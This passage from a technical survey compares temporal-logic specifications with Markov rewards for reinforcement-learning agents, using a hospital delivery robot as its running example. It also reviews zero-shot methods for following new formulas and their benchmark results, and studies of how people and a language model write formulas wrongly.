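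One remedy is to write the automaton directly or to use a language that includes regular expressions. De Giacomo and Vardi's linear dynamic logic is such a language for finite traces, and it can describe everything a finite automaton can. Another is to give the robot a clock that makes a proposition "even" true at every second step. The requirement then becomes G(even → p), and the counting moves into the labelling function.

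Abel and Ho list regular expressions among the things temporal logic can express, citing work on reward machines. Reward machines can express all regular expressions, but plain LTL can express only some of them, and neither can keep an unbounded count.

### The reward hypothesis

The dispute over what rewards can express predates these comparisons. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, formulated the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

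The reward hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one particular memoryless policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can give a reward of +1 for every action the policy would take and −1 for any other.

It fails once the goal is a set of acceptable policies, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows. Its counterexample involves an "exclusive or", which Subramani and colleagues adapt. In a hospital version, the robot shuttles between two wards and can use lift A or lift B in each direction. To spread the wear, the designer wants it to go out by one lift and come back by the other, and doesn't mind which is which. Consider its reward for the trip back:

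- Out by A and back by B must beat A both ways, so B must pay more on the way back.
- Out by B and back by A must beat B both ways, so A must pay more on the way back.

No Markovian reward satisfies both conditions. A reward machine that records which lift the robot took last can satisfy them, and so can the formula G((A → X B) ∧ (B → X A)), where A means that the robot is taking lift A and B means that it is taking lift B.

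*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves similar results for goals defined as rankings of policies or of trajectories. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it. In an informal restatement, Abel and Ho claim that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, a designer can reward whichever actions are acceptable.

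Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that Markovian rewards also can't express some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a task might require that a robot can always get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there. LTL can't express this directly either, because a trace contains only what happened. The designer would need a proposition that marks the cells from which the robot can reach the charger.

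### When rewards are enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* neither accepts nor rejects the hypothesis. It states the conditions on preferences under which a Markovian reward exists. Four of them are the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility, applied here to lotteries over histories:

- Any two lotteries are comparable, so one is better or they are equally good.
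- If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If A is better than B and B better than C, a mixture of A and C with enough weight on A is better than B, and one with enough weight on C is worse (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better (independence).

Satisfaction probability meets all four axioms, because it is the average of a score that is 1 or 0 for each run. The continuity axiom is about mixing options through a single random choice. If a robot chooses once, driving into the puddle with probability α and otherwise staying parked, it satisfies G¬w with probability 1 − α, which has no jump. The jump in the wet-floor example comes from repeating the risk at every step, so it doesn't violate continuity.

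The axiom that temporal objectives tend to break is the fifth, temporal γ-indifference. It requires preferences to have the same structure as discounted rewards, where putting the same transition in front of two histories adds the same reward to both and multiplies the difference between their values by that transition's discount factor.

Suppose one drive ends at the ward and another stops short of it. If neither follows a visit to the pharmacy, neither is a delivery, so the difference between them is 0. If both follow a visit to the pharmacy, only the first is a delivery, and the difference is 1. A discount factor can only multiply the difference, so it cannot turn 0 into 1. As before, adding a sensor that reports a loaded tray fixes this problem.

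The theorem also allows the discount factor to vary between transitions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly conclude that preferences may require a multiplier as well as a reward, and that adding up rewards is enough only under an additivity axiom.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also assumes a rule for comparing policies based on their histories. As Abel and Ho explain it, one policy is better than another if, from some point on, its outcomes so far are always preferable. By this rule, a robot that risks the wet floor once in a million steps ranks above one that risks it once in a hundred, because the first robot is more likely to be dry at every later step. The LTL formula ranks them equally because it applies only to the completed infinite run.

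*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that the axioms behind rewards exclude some preferences. Anyone who uses a reward accepts that all outcomes are comparable and that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. A nurse may reject both assumptions, and she may have no view on whether a patient's privacy matters more than a prompt delivery. A single temporal logic formula doesn't help her, because the probability of satisfying it also places every policy on one scale.

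### When goals conflict

The delivery formula joins two goals with "and", which fixes their trade-off in a way the designer may not notice. A robot that stays dry and delivers nothing scores 0, the same as one that drives into the puddle. So the robot should attempt the delivery even if the move into the ward slips 99% of the time, because a 1% chance of success is better than none.

A designer who wants a different trade-off can split the formula and give each part a weight, in the same way that Bacchus and colleagues attached a number to each of several formulas in 1996. The robot then maximises

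w₁ · P(G¬w) + w₂ · P(F(m ∧ F d)).

If the agent slips past the ward, it can still turn round and deliver, so attempting the delivery risks only getting wet. The attempt is worthwhile if the probability of slipping is below w₂/w₁, where w₁ is the weight for staying dry and w₂ is the weight for delivering. With weights of 5 and 1, the limit is 20%.

The designer can also rank the formulas. The robot then maximises the probability of the first and uses the second only to break ties. The three approaches recommend different behaviour:

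| Objective | Slips once in a million | Slips 10% of the time | Slips 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one formula, joined by "and" | deliver | deliver | deliver |
| weights 5 and 1 | deliver | deliver | stay away |
| staying dry first, delivery second | stay away | stay away | stay away |

Ranking safety above delivery makes the robot useless as soon as a delivery carries any risk. It also breaks the continuity axiom, because no chance of a delivery, however high, makes up for the smallest chance of getting wet. Subramani and colleagues show that some rankings of this kind cannot be reproduced by any function that assigns one number to each policy. Weights avoid both problems, but someone has to choose them, which brings back some of the tuning that formulas were supposed to remove.

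Weights also solve the problem of the three deliveries. If "reach the ward" and "reach the ward within four moves" are worth 1 each, the fast delivery scores 2, the slow one 1 and the failed one 0. A single reward machine can combine several weighted formulas, so the existing learning methods still apply.

Some objectives cannot be expressed by any score on individual runs. Suppose a manager wants at least 95% of deliveries to succeed and doesn't care about any improvement beyond that. If successful runs score higher, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time ranks above one that succeeds 95% of the time, though the manager considers them equally good. The requirement is about the probability of success, so it has to be a constraint on the policy.

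Subramani and colleagues include formalisms that cover such cases, but they suspect that none of the most expressive ones is tractable in general. They don't measure how hard each formalism is to optimise, so a designer can't use their study to judge how much expressive power is worth the added difficulty.

### Conditions on data

Olivieri and colleagues use a version of first-order temporal logic for finite traces, which lets them write conditions on data into formulas, such as a limit on an object's weight. In one of their examples, a car has to reach one point and then another without entering an unsafe area. The formula has the same shape as the delivery formula, but inequalities over the car's coordinates replace m, d and w.

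The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it is satisfiable. Part of the difficulty comes from terms that refer to a variable's value at the next step, as in "the battery never loses more than 5% in one step". Olivieri and colleagues leave these terms out and replace each remaining condition with a letter. This makes the car's formula an ordinary LTLf formula, which existing software turns into an automaton. At every step, a general-purpose solver checks which conditions hold, so the designer does not have to program a labelling function.

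After this replacement, the language describes exactly the same patterns over time as LTLf. It adds richer conditions at each step, but it still can't express "on every even step". Its quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") apply only within a single step. A formula can therefore require the robot to arrive at the ward with package H123, but it can't state in general that the robot must hand over the same package it collected. If the list of packages is known, the designer can write one clause for each.

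Olivieri and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in a parking lot and on a simulated robot arm. For the car, they ran 20 independent experiments on each of four tasks. The combination of counterfactual experiences and hindsight replay performed best or close to best on every task, and on one of the hardest it was the only method that learned to succeed. All the methods used the same kind of formula, so the results support the learning technique but don't test whether designers make fewer mistakes when they write conditions into the formula instead of programming them separately.

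## Can one agent follow formulas it was not trained on?

When the nurse cancels the delivery and sends the robot for laundry, the formula changes, and so does its automaton. A policy trained for the delivery has never learned what to do in the states of the laundry automaton. Retraining is slow even in simple test worlds, where *One Subgoal at a Time* reports about three hours and 15 million simulated steps to train an agent. The designer can't train a policy for every formula in advance either, because with 12 places to visit, there are already 1,320 ways to ask for three different ones in a fixed order.

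Several groups have therefore trained single policies that take both the task and the state of the environment as input. They want the agent to satisfy a new formula on the first attempt, without further training, which they call zero-shot generalisation. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the task the policy receives.

### How much of the task the policy receives

LTL2Action, a 2021 method by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the whole remaining formula. Progression updates the formula after every step, and a graph neural network, which processes nodes and the links between them, turns the formula's syntax tree into a list of numbers for the policy. In the tree for F(m ∧ F d), the outer F links to "and", which links to m and the inner F.

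RAD-embeddings, which Yalcinkaya and co-workers published in 2024, represents each task as a finite automaton. Before the agent learns to act, a separate network learns to compress automata into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The policy then receives the embedding of the current task's automaton.

GCRL-LTL, by Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), separates planning from movement. The policy learns only to reach one proposition at a time. A search over the automaton determines which propositions to visit and in what order.

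*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) also plans with the automaton, but its policy receives the whole planned sequence of subgoals. GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time*, goes back to giving the policy only the current subgoal and what the agent must avoid while pursuing it.

| Method | What the policy receives | Can it handle endless tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the whole remaining formula | no |
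| RAD-embeddings | a summary of the whole automaton | no |
| DeepLTL | a planned sequence of subgoals | yes |
| GCRL-LTL | the next proposition in a plan | yes |
| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal | yes |

A policy that receives more of the task can prepare for later steps, but it also encounters more inputs unlike any it was trained on.

### One formula through two methods

Suppose the floor in cell 0 of the corridor has dried, and the hospital has put a medicine cupboard there. The proposition c is true at the cupboard. The wet patch is now in a new cell 6, just beyond the pharmacy. The nurse accepts medicine from either source, so the formula is

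F((m ∨ c) ∧ F d) ∧ G¬w.

The robot starts in cell 3. It has trained with all four propositions but never with this formula. The automaton has the same four states as the delivery automaton, but {c} now also leads from "need medicine" to "need delivery". No cell has two propositions, so this example can omit labels such as {m, d}.

DeepLTL then works as follows:

1. It searches the automaton for paths to an accepting state that the run can keep revisiting. The only one here goes from "need medicine" to "need delivery" to "done", and stays there.
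2. For each step of the path, it lists the labels that lead to the next state and those that lead off the path. This gives the sequence (reach {m} or {c}, avoid {w}), then (reach {d}, avoid {w}), then avoid {w} for good.
3. A neural network turns the sequence into a list of numbers. It reads the sequence from the end to the beginning, because the earliest subgoals matter most for the next action. The endless part appears a fixed number of times.
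4. If there are several paths, as with errands in any order, a learned value function scores each sequence and the agent follows the best.
5. The policy acts until the automaton changes state, and the procedure starts again from there.

A well-trained policy goes left because the trip through the cupboard takes four moves and the trip through the pharmacy takes six. With γ = 0.9 and a reward on delivery, the trips are worth 0.73 and 0.59 respectively. The policy can take this difference into account because the ward is part of its input.

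GenZ-LTL uses the same automaton but treats the two sources as separate subgoals, (reach {m}, avoid {w}) and (reach {c}, avoid {w}). For each subgoal, one learned function estimates how soon the robot will get there, and another estimates the worst safety violation on the way. The robot can stay dry on both trips, so the choice depends on speed. The pharmacy is two moves away (value 0.9) and the cupboard is three (value 0.81), so the robot goes right. Once it has the medicine, its next subgoal is (reach {d}, avoid {w}), and it reaches the ward after six moves in total.

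Both methods train on subgoals instead of formulas. Jackermeier and Abate generate random sequences, starting with single subgoals and working up to sequences of three in their letter world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. GenZ-LTL draws a subgoal from all possible subgoals, draws another when the agent reaches it, and ends the episode if the agent commits a violation. It treats avoidance as a hard constraint, much as ACQL does, so a faster route can't make up for a violation.

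DeepLTL, in contrast, discounts every step because Jackermeier and Abate consider efficiency important in practice. They acknowledge that the resulting policy may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. For example, it may risk the dead end described earlier. They explain how to use eventual discounting instead but haven't tested that version.

### When the best next step is the wrong one

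Short-sighted choice makes GenZ-LTL take two extra moves in the corridor, but the consequences can be much worse. In the earlier example of the two rooms with locking doors, the policy would receive only "reach blue" and could lock itself into the wrong room.

GenZ-LTL does have a remedy for subgoals that are impossible from the start. If the agent hasn't reached its subgoal after somewhat longer than the longest time it needed in training, it gives up and tries another. *One Subgoal at a Time* tests this with the formula

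¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta)

in a world where the blue and green zones don't overlap and lie closer to the agent than the magenta one. The agent usually tries for "blue and green" first, times out, and then heads for magenta, while agents trained with the other methods tend to get stuck. Switching is safe here because the agent has avoided yellow throughout the failed attempt.

However, a robot stuck behind a locked door is still stuck after a timeout. *One Subgoal at a Time* acknowledges that the method can run out of subgoals and report failure even though a different sequence would have satisfied the formula. If the agent can restart in the same environment, it can try the possible sequences one by one. In a hospital, each restart would require someone to let the robot out and put everything back.

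Planning ahead also matters for safety. Jackermeier and Abate built a layout of coloured zones for the task "reach green or yellow without touching blue, and visit magenta". Green was hard to reach without touching blue, so yellow was the better choice. GCRL-LTL, which considers safety only while moving and not while planning, succeeded in 9.2% of runs. LTL2Action, which receives the whole formula, succeeded in 50.2%, and DeepLTL in 79.6%. GenZ-LTL wasn't part of this test. It estimates safety for the current subgoal, so it would probably detect the danger on the way to green, but it doesn't estimate the dangers after that subgoal.

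The published comparisons show little of this drawback. On four fairly short formulas in the zone world, GenZ-LTL averaged 255 steps in successful runs and DeepLTL 220, but GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99% of runs and DeepLTL in 91%. On four longer formulas, GenZ-LTL did better on both measures, averaging 409 steps to DeepLTL's 505 and succeeding in 98% of runs to DeepLTL's 87%.

The test worlds are forgiving, however. The letter world is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each appearing twice, and an agent that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the other. The zone world is an open field with two zones of each colour. No doors lock, nothing runs out, and an agent that picks the wrong zone can always drive to another. All formulas in the main tests were satisfiable. A short-sighted agent can do very well here, so the results are weak evidence about buildings where early choices rule out later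 ones.

### A benchmark for unfamiliar formulas

*SpecRLBench*, from April 2026, is the broadest comparison of the five methods so far. It offers 19 variants of three environments: the letter grid, the coloured zones and a simulated robot arm. In the zones, the agent can be a point robot, a car or a four-legged "ant", with distance sensors or a camera, and the zones can move. The arm has to reach some coloured regions and avoid others, but it never has to grasp anything.

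Its main test compares familiar formulas, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, with unfamiliar ones, which are mostly longer and more deeply nested. An unfamiliar one in the letter world is

¬b U ((c ∨ d) ∧ (¬e U (f ∧ F(g ∧ (¬h U (i ∧ F l)))))).

The success rates below are averages over five training runs with different random seeds and 100 test runs for each training run. The arrows point from familiar to unfamiliar formulas.

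| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action almost completely fails on unfamiliar formulas, while GenZ-LTL hardly gets worse. LTL2Action's policy receives the whole formula, so a long one gives it a syntax tree unlike any it trained on. GenZ-LTL breaks the same formula into single subgoals. Its training covers the whole range of those, so its policy never receives anything new, even when the formula as a whole is unfamiliar.

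*SpecRLBench* and *One Subgoal at a Time* have the same four authors, Guo, Işık, Ahmad and Li, so the group that built the benchmark also built the method that ranks first on it. They ran the official code of every method, adjusted some parameters to make the comparison fair, and published the benchmark's code. But they chose the worlds and the formulas, and in the work discussed here, no independent group has yet confirmed the ranking.

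On four letter-world formulas, Jackermeier and Abate measured success rates of 97% to 100% for DeepLTL. *One Subgoal at a Time*, by Guo and co-workers, reports 81% to 91% for the same method on the same formulas. Almost none of the failures were violations, so the agent must have run out of time. The results differ possibly because Jackermeier and Abate describe an agent that draws its actions at random from the policy's distribution, whereas Guo and co-workers removed the randomness, which can trap an agent in a loop on a grid. In the zone world, where movement is continuous, the two papers' figures for DeepLTL differ by at most two percentage points. GenZ-LTL reached at least 96% on the same four letter-world formulas without any randomness, so it may lead there partly because it gets stuck less often.

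The two groups also report different results on long tasks. Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on chains of 12 letters, four times as long as any sequence in its training, and it completed 98% of them. On tasks with six letters to reach and another to avoid on the way to each, DeepLTL completed 95%, while GCRL-LTL completed 62% and LTL2Action completed 13%. In *SpecRLBench*, DeepLTL's success rate falls steadily as chains grow from two subgoals to ten.

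The papers agree that a formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on a formula with 11 propositions and an automaton of 656 states, and it succeeded in 98% of runs. It succeeded in only 82% on a much shorter formula, ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), where the agent must avoid five letters that each appear twice on the grid, leaving few safe squares to move through. In *SpecRLBench*, even GenZ-LTL succeeds less often as the number of things to avoid grows.

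Working with automata also lets DeepLTL perform tasks that LTL can't express. In one test, the agent had to reach blue after an even number of visits to green, and yellow after an even number of visits to magenta. It succeeded in 96% of runs. RAD-embeddings, which also starts from automata, succeeded equally often but took about 80 more steps on average.

### Endless tasks and several robots

*SpecRLBench* tests the three methods that can handle endless tasks. The tasks involve patrolling, responding to requests, or settling in one place for good. Each task also has places that the agent must never enter, and the table gives the share of runs in which it entered one.

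| World and task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, response | 47% | 21% | 1% |
| Letters, patrol | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| Zones, response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Zones, patrol | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Zones, settling | 23% | 17% | 4% |

In the letter patrol task, the agent must repeatedly visit five letters while avoiding six others. Among runs without a violation, GenZ-LTL made about 50 visits to accepting states, while DeepLTL made 13 and GCRL-LTL made two. With the arm, GenZ-LTL had violations in at most 1% of runs and DeepLTL in at most 6%. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL both use a threshold for what counts as too dangerous, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another.

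These rates apply to runs of limited length, but the formulas forbid a violation at any time. If the risk stays constant, an agent that commits violations in 4% of runs has about an even chance of committing at least one while patrolling for the length of 17 runs. Under the same assumption, its probability of satisfying the formula on an endless task is zero, as it is for the robot that may slip on its way to the ward.

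*SpecRLBench* also tests copies of the same policies in worlds with several agents, although none of the methods was designed for that. In these tests, which don't count collisions, a central coordinator follows the automaton for the joint formula and assigns each agent its own part.

| Task for two robots | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| each has its own task | 60% | 63% | 80% |
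| both must be in the same colour at the same time | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| a mixture of the two | 63% | 57% | 80% |

On the joint tasks, GenZ-LTL violated the formula in only 1% of runs, and in another 30% the robots ran out of time. The robots' policies can't communicate, and each receives only its own subgoal. If two robots have to lift a bed together, the one that arrives first gets no signal to wait. On endless tasks for two robots, the violation rate was 6% to 8% for GenZ-LTL, 17% to 48% for DeepLTL and 25% to 27% for GCRL-LTL.

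### New propositions

All these tests build new formulas from propositions the agent saw in training. Suppose the hospital opens an X-ray room, and the nurse wants to use a new proposition x. DeepLTL has learned a separate list of numbers for each label that appeared in training, so it has none for {x}. The automaton for F x is easy to build, but the policy can't act on it.

Training with more propositions from the start can make an agent less reliable. Jackermeier and Abate retrained DeepLTL in a flat world with 8, 12, 16 and 20 coloured regions. Success generally fell as regions were added, and results varied more between training runs. They point out that if training leaves the agent unable to reach one region, it fails every formula that requires a visit there.

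GenZ-LTL partly avoids the problem by removing the names of the propositions. For a given subgoal, the agent only needs to know where its target is and what to avoid. In the zone world, the robot has a distance sensor for each colour. For the subgoal "reach blue, avoid green and yellow", GenZ-LTL labels the blue sensor's readings "target" and merges the green and yellow readings into one "avoid" set by taking the shorter distance in each direction. The policy receives two sets of readings, however many colours there are. Without this step, a subgoal in the letter world would need a code of 12 + 2¹² = 4,108 bits.

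A robot that senses the X-ray room in the same way as the ward could therefore use x immediately. *One Subgoal at a Time* claims that the method extends to new propositions of this kind. This requires the sensors for all propositions to be interchangeable. A robot that measures distances to rooms could handle "at the X-ray room" but not "the patient is asleep", which no distance sensor can detect. *SpecRLBench* lists adapting to unseen propositions among the underexplored challenges.

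### Composing skills

*One Subgoal at a Time* suggests that future work could use the logical structure within a subgoal, such as "at the pharmacy and not on the wet floor". Nangue Tasse and colleagues do this in *Skill Machines*. With three propositions, a subgoal could require any of 2⁸ = 256 conditions, and the agent might have to maintain any of 256 conditions on the way. Larger vocabularies have too many combinations to learn a skill for each, so the agent in *Skill Machines* learns only a few basic skills and computes the others.

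A basic skill is a table or network of values, with a separate value for each way a trip could end. An ending includes the propositions true at the final position and, for each constraint, whether the agent broke it on the way. To combine two skills, the agent compares their values for each ending and takes the larger for "or" and the smaller for "and". For "not", it subtracts a single skill's value from the sum of the highest and lowest values possible for that ending.

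Suppose a robot can reach the pharmacy in six moves on dry floor or in three across a wet patch, and the ward is two moves away. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end, the values are:

| How the trip ends | Reach the pharmacy | Touch the wet floor | Don't touch it | Reach the pharmacy without touching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the pharmacy, dry | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| at the pharmacy, wet | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
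| at the ward, dry | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A robot with only the skill in the second column picks the ending with the highest value, 0.81, and drives through the puddle. The last column shows the smaller of the values for "reach the pharmacy" and "don't touch it" in each row. The highest value in that column is 0.59, for the dry route, so a robot using it takes that route, although it has never trained on the combination.

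For a new formula, Nangue Tasse and colleagues build a reward machine, use value iteration to choose a goal in each of the machine's states, and compose the matching skill from existing ones. They prove that the agent will complete the task and respect its constraints if the necessary goals are reachable. The proof assumes that an action always has the same outcome in a given state, so it doesn't cover a robot that may slip. The method also only handles tasks that finite automata can describe, which excludes endless patrols. A new proposition requires a new skill, and the existing skills don't yet have values for end states that involve it.

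The guarantee is that the robot will complete the task, but not necessarily by the shortest route. In the corridor with the cupboard, the composed skill for "need medicine" is "reach the pharmacy or the cupboard without touching the wet floor". That skill ends when the robot has the medicine, so the robot goes to the nearer source and needs six moves, as with GenZ-LTL. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show that ordinary reinforcement learning can then improve the composed behaviour. The nurse's robot could start the new job at once and learn the shorter route later, if the job comes up often enough to be worth the training.

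## Where do the formulas come from, and how often are they wrong?

When the nurse gives the robot a new job, a person has to write it as a formula, a language model has to translate it into one from English, or an algorithm has to infer one from examples. All three methods sometimes produce a wrong formula, and an agent that follows unfamiliar formulas well will carry out a wrong one as reliably as a right one.

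### Formulas that people write

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), the first study of LTL misconceptions, grew out of a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, the study surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas for English sentences, and judged whether traces satisfied formulas. Most questions were about a panel with three coloured lights.

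In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later put similar questions to other students and to people at a research symposium on LTLf. The first three rows below come from the 2022 study and the rest from this follow-up.

| Group | People | Wrong descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| logic students, written survey | 57 | 23% | 47% |
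| logic students, thinking aloud | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| researchers with some LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| embedded-systems students, before any lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| the same course, after a lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |
| students on a course that uses LTLf, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| the same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| symposium on LTLf | 24 | 20% | 34% |

Every group found writing formulas harder than reading them. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the questions varied between groups. The symposium result may also understate attendees' ability, since they had 15 minutes set aside for the survey and only 11 of the 24 respondents claimed to know LTLf. Still, people with research experience got about three in ten formulas wrong, even though the sentences described only three lights.

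One mistake in the 2022 catalogue is writing (x U y) ∧ F z instead of x U (y ∧ F z). This moves "eventually z" outside the brackets, so z no longer has to come after y. In the delivery formula, the same mistake turns F(m ∧ F d) into F m ∧ F d, which allows the robot to visit the ward first.

A test run may not reveal the error. From cell 3, the robot needs six moves to visit both places in either order, so a robot that follows the wrong formula may happen to go to the pharmacy first. From cell 4, it will go there first if it takes the shortest route, because that order takes five moves and the other takes seven. A designer who only starts the robot near the pharmacy would therefore see only correct deliveries. From cell 2, the shortest route goes to the ward first, and the robot arrives at the bedside with nothing to deliver.

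The most common error in writing formulas was a wrong "always" (G), usually a missing one. Greenman and colleagues found it in 64 of 398 answers. Without the G, the fire alarm rule G(alarm → F exit) becomes alarm → F exit, which only covers an alarm at step 0. If the alarm is silent when the robot starts, the formula is already true, and the robot can ignore every later alarm.

Participants in the follow-up study had to write a formula meaning "red is on exactly once". Fourteen people, some from the symposium, wrote F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This means that red eventually comes on for a last time, but it could have been on any number of times before. For the robot, F(d ∧ X G ¬d) would allow a hundred visits to the ward, provided that it never returned after the last one. The formula for "exactly one visit" is ¬d U (d ∧ X G ¬d).

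### Checking a formula

Mistakes in writing formulas would matter less if someone else could catch them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people check formulas in signal temporal logic, the language with time windows and measured quantities. Their 62 participants came from a volunteer pool open to the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems.

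Each participant saw 30 pairs of a map and a formula, drawn from a set of 60. The map showed a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red players. The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. They could answer "yes", "no, because some plan that satisfies the formula loses", or "no, because no plan can satisfy the formula". Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

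Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%. But half of the formulas were valid, so answering "yes" every time would average 50%.

Participants leaned towards "yes". Most of their answers were right when the formula was valid and wrong when it permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reader who did the same with F m ∧ F d would miss its problem, because the first run that comes to mind goes to the pharmacy and then to the ward, which satisfies the formula.

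The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28), and they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text.

These results weaken the case that a nurse could check an objective by reading its formula. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. However, the task in their own experiment was demanding. Participants had to work out what a formula implied on a particular map, and the formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, whereas the delivery formula has about ten. The experiment also had no group that checked reward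 functions, so it doesn't show that formulas are harder to check than reward functions.

Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a formula, or asking people to choose between several formulas instead of approving one. Either might help the nurse. If she sees one run that visits the ward first and another that visits the pharmacy first, she can say which is a delivery without knowing any logic.

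### Translation from English

A language model can spare the nurse the logic altogether. Fang, Jin and colleagues, in *RESTL*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, trained one to translate English sentences into signal temporal logic. They started from LLaMA 3-8B, a fairly small open model, and proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned the model on pairs of sentences and formulas.
2. The model wrote several candidate formulas for each sentence, and four measures scored them. One checks whether the candidate contains the same inequalities as the reference formula, one compares its length with the reference, and one measures the overlap between the two strings of symbols. The fourth turns the candidate back into English and compares it with the original sentence.
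3. For each measure, a separate reward model learned to predict which of two candidates would score higher, starting with easy examples.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the translator to raise a weighted sum of the four predictions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

They used two datasets, with 14,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples from each. A grammar generated one of them, DeepSTL. For the other, STL-DivEn, GPT-4 wrote examples and people verified them. The main result is "formula accuracy", which measures exact matches between the symbols of the generated formula and those of the reference:

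| System | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 23% |
| KGST, the best earlier method | 56% | 45% |
| RESTL | 68% | 60% |

The GPT-4 version dates from January 2024, so the table says little about how well the language models of late 2026 would do.

It also doesn't show how often a formula had the right meaning. Suppose the reference is F(m ∧ F d) and we score two translations against it with ROUGE-L, the overlap measure that RESTL uses in training. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of symbols that appears in the same order in both strings, doubles its length, and divides by the combined length of the strings.

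| Translation | Same meaning as the reference? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| F m ∧ F d | no | 0.83 |
| F(F d ∧ m) | yes | 0.71 |

The correct translation loses because it lists the two conditions in the other order. The wrong one lacks only a pair of brackets.

Such measures can miss that two differently written formulas mean the same thing, so Fang and colleagues also had five trained annotators compare outputs on 100 examples without knowing which system had produced them. On STL-DivEn, the annotators preferred RESTL's formula to GPT-4's in 61% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4's in 13.5%. They judged readability as well as correctness, and they compared the formulas only with each other, so they could prefer one even when both were wrong.

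Fang and colleagues came closer to an absolute figure by counting the errors in 100 of RESTL's formulas. They found 6 in the basic propositions, 15 in the operators, 18 in the numbers and 14 cases of redundancy. That makes 53 errors in all, compared with 107 for the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning. An error classed as redundancy can change a formula's meaning. In the paper's example, the sentence says that a temperature rises above 30°C at some time between the second and fourth hour, but the formula labelled redundant requires it to stay above 30°C for those two hours.

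The reference formula can also be wrong. To introduce the logic, Fang and colleagues translate a rule for a car's transmission: whenever the velocity exceeds 40, the engine speed must drop below 2,500 "within four time units". They write the second half as F[1,4](RPM < 2500), but an engine that dips below 2,500 only during the first time unit satisfies the sentence and still violates this formula. A translator that copied this pattern would be marked fully correct.

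An accurate translation of a sentence may still not be what the speaker wanted. If the nurse says "go to the pharmacy and the ward", F m ∧ F d is accurate, but it allows either order. She didn't state the order because any colleague would know it. Translating the formula back into English, as RESTL does in training, can catch a formula that departs from her sentence, but it can't recover the order she left out.

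### Formulas from good and bad runs

Instead of describing the task, the nurse can sort some of the robot's runs into successes and failures. An algorithm then looks for a formula that is true of every success and false of every failure.

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a formula can be learned from successful and failed runs, using a robot that collects rubbish from an office and empties it into a container. The robot visits the office (o) and then the container (c) in the one successful run, and visits them in the opposite order in the failed run. The formula F(o ∧ F X c) separates the two runs by requiring a visit to the container strictly after a visit to the office. The paper then adds two failed runs in which the robot visits both places in the right order but also enters a wet area (w).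 The old formula is true of these runs too, so the algorithm has to extend it, for example to F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G¬w.

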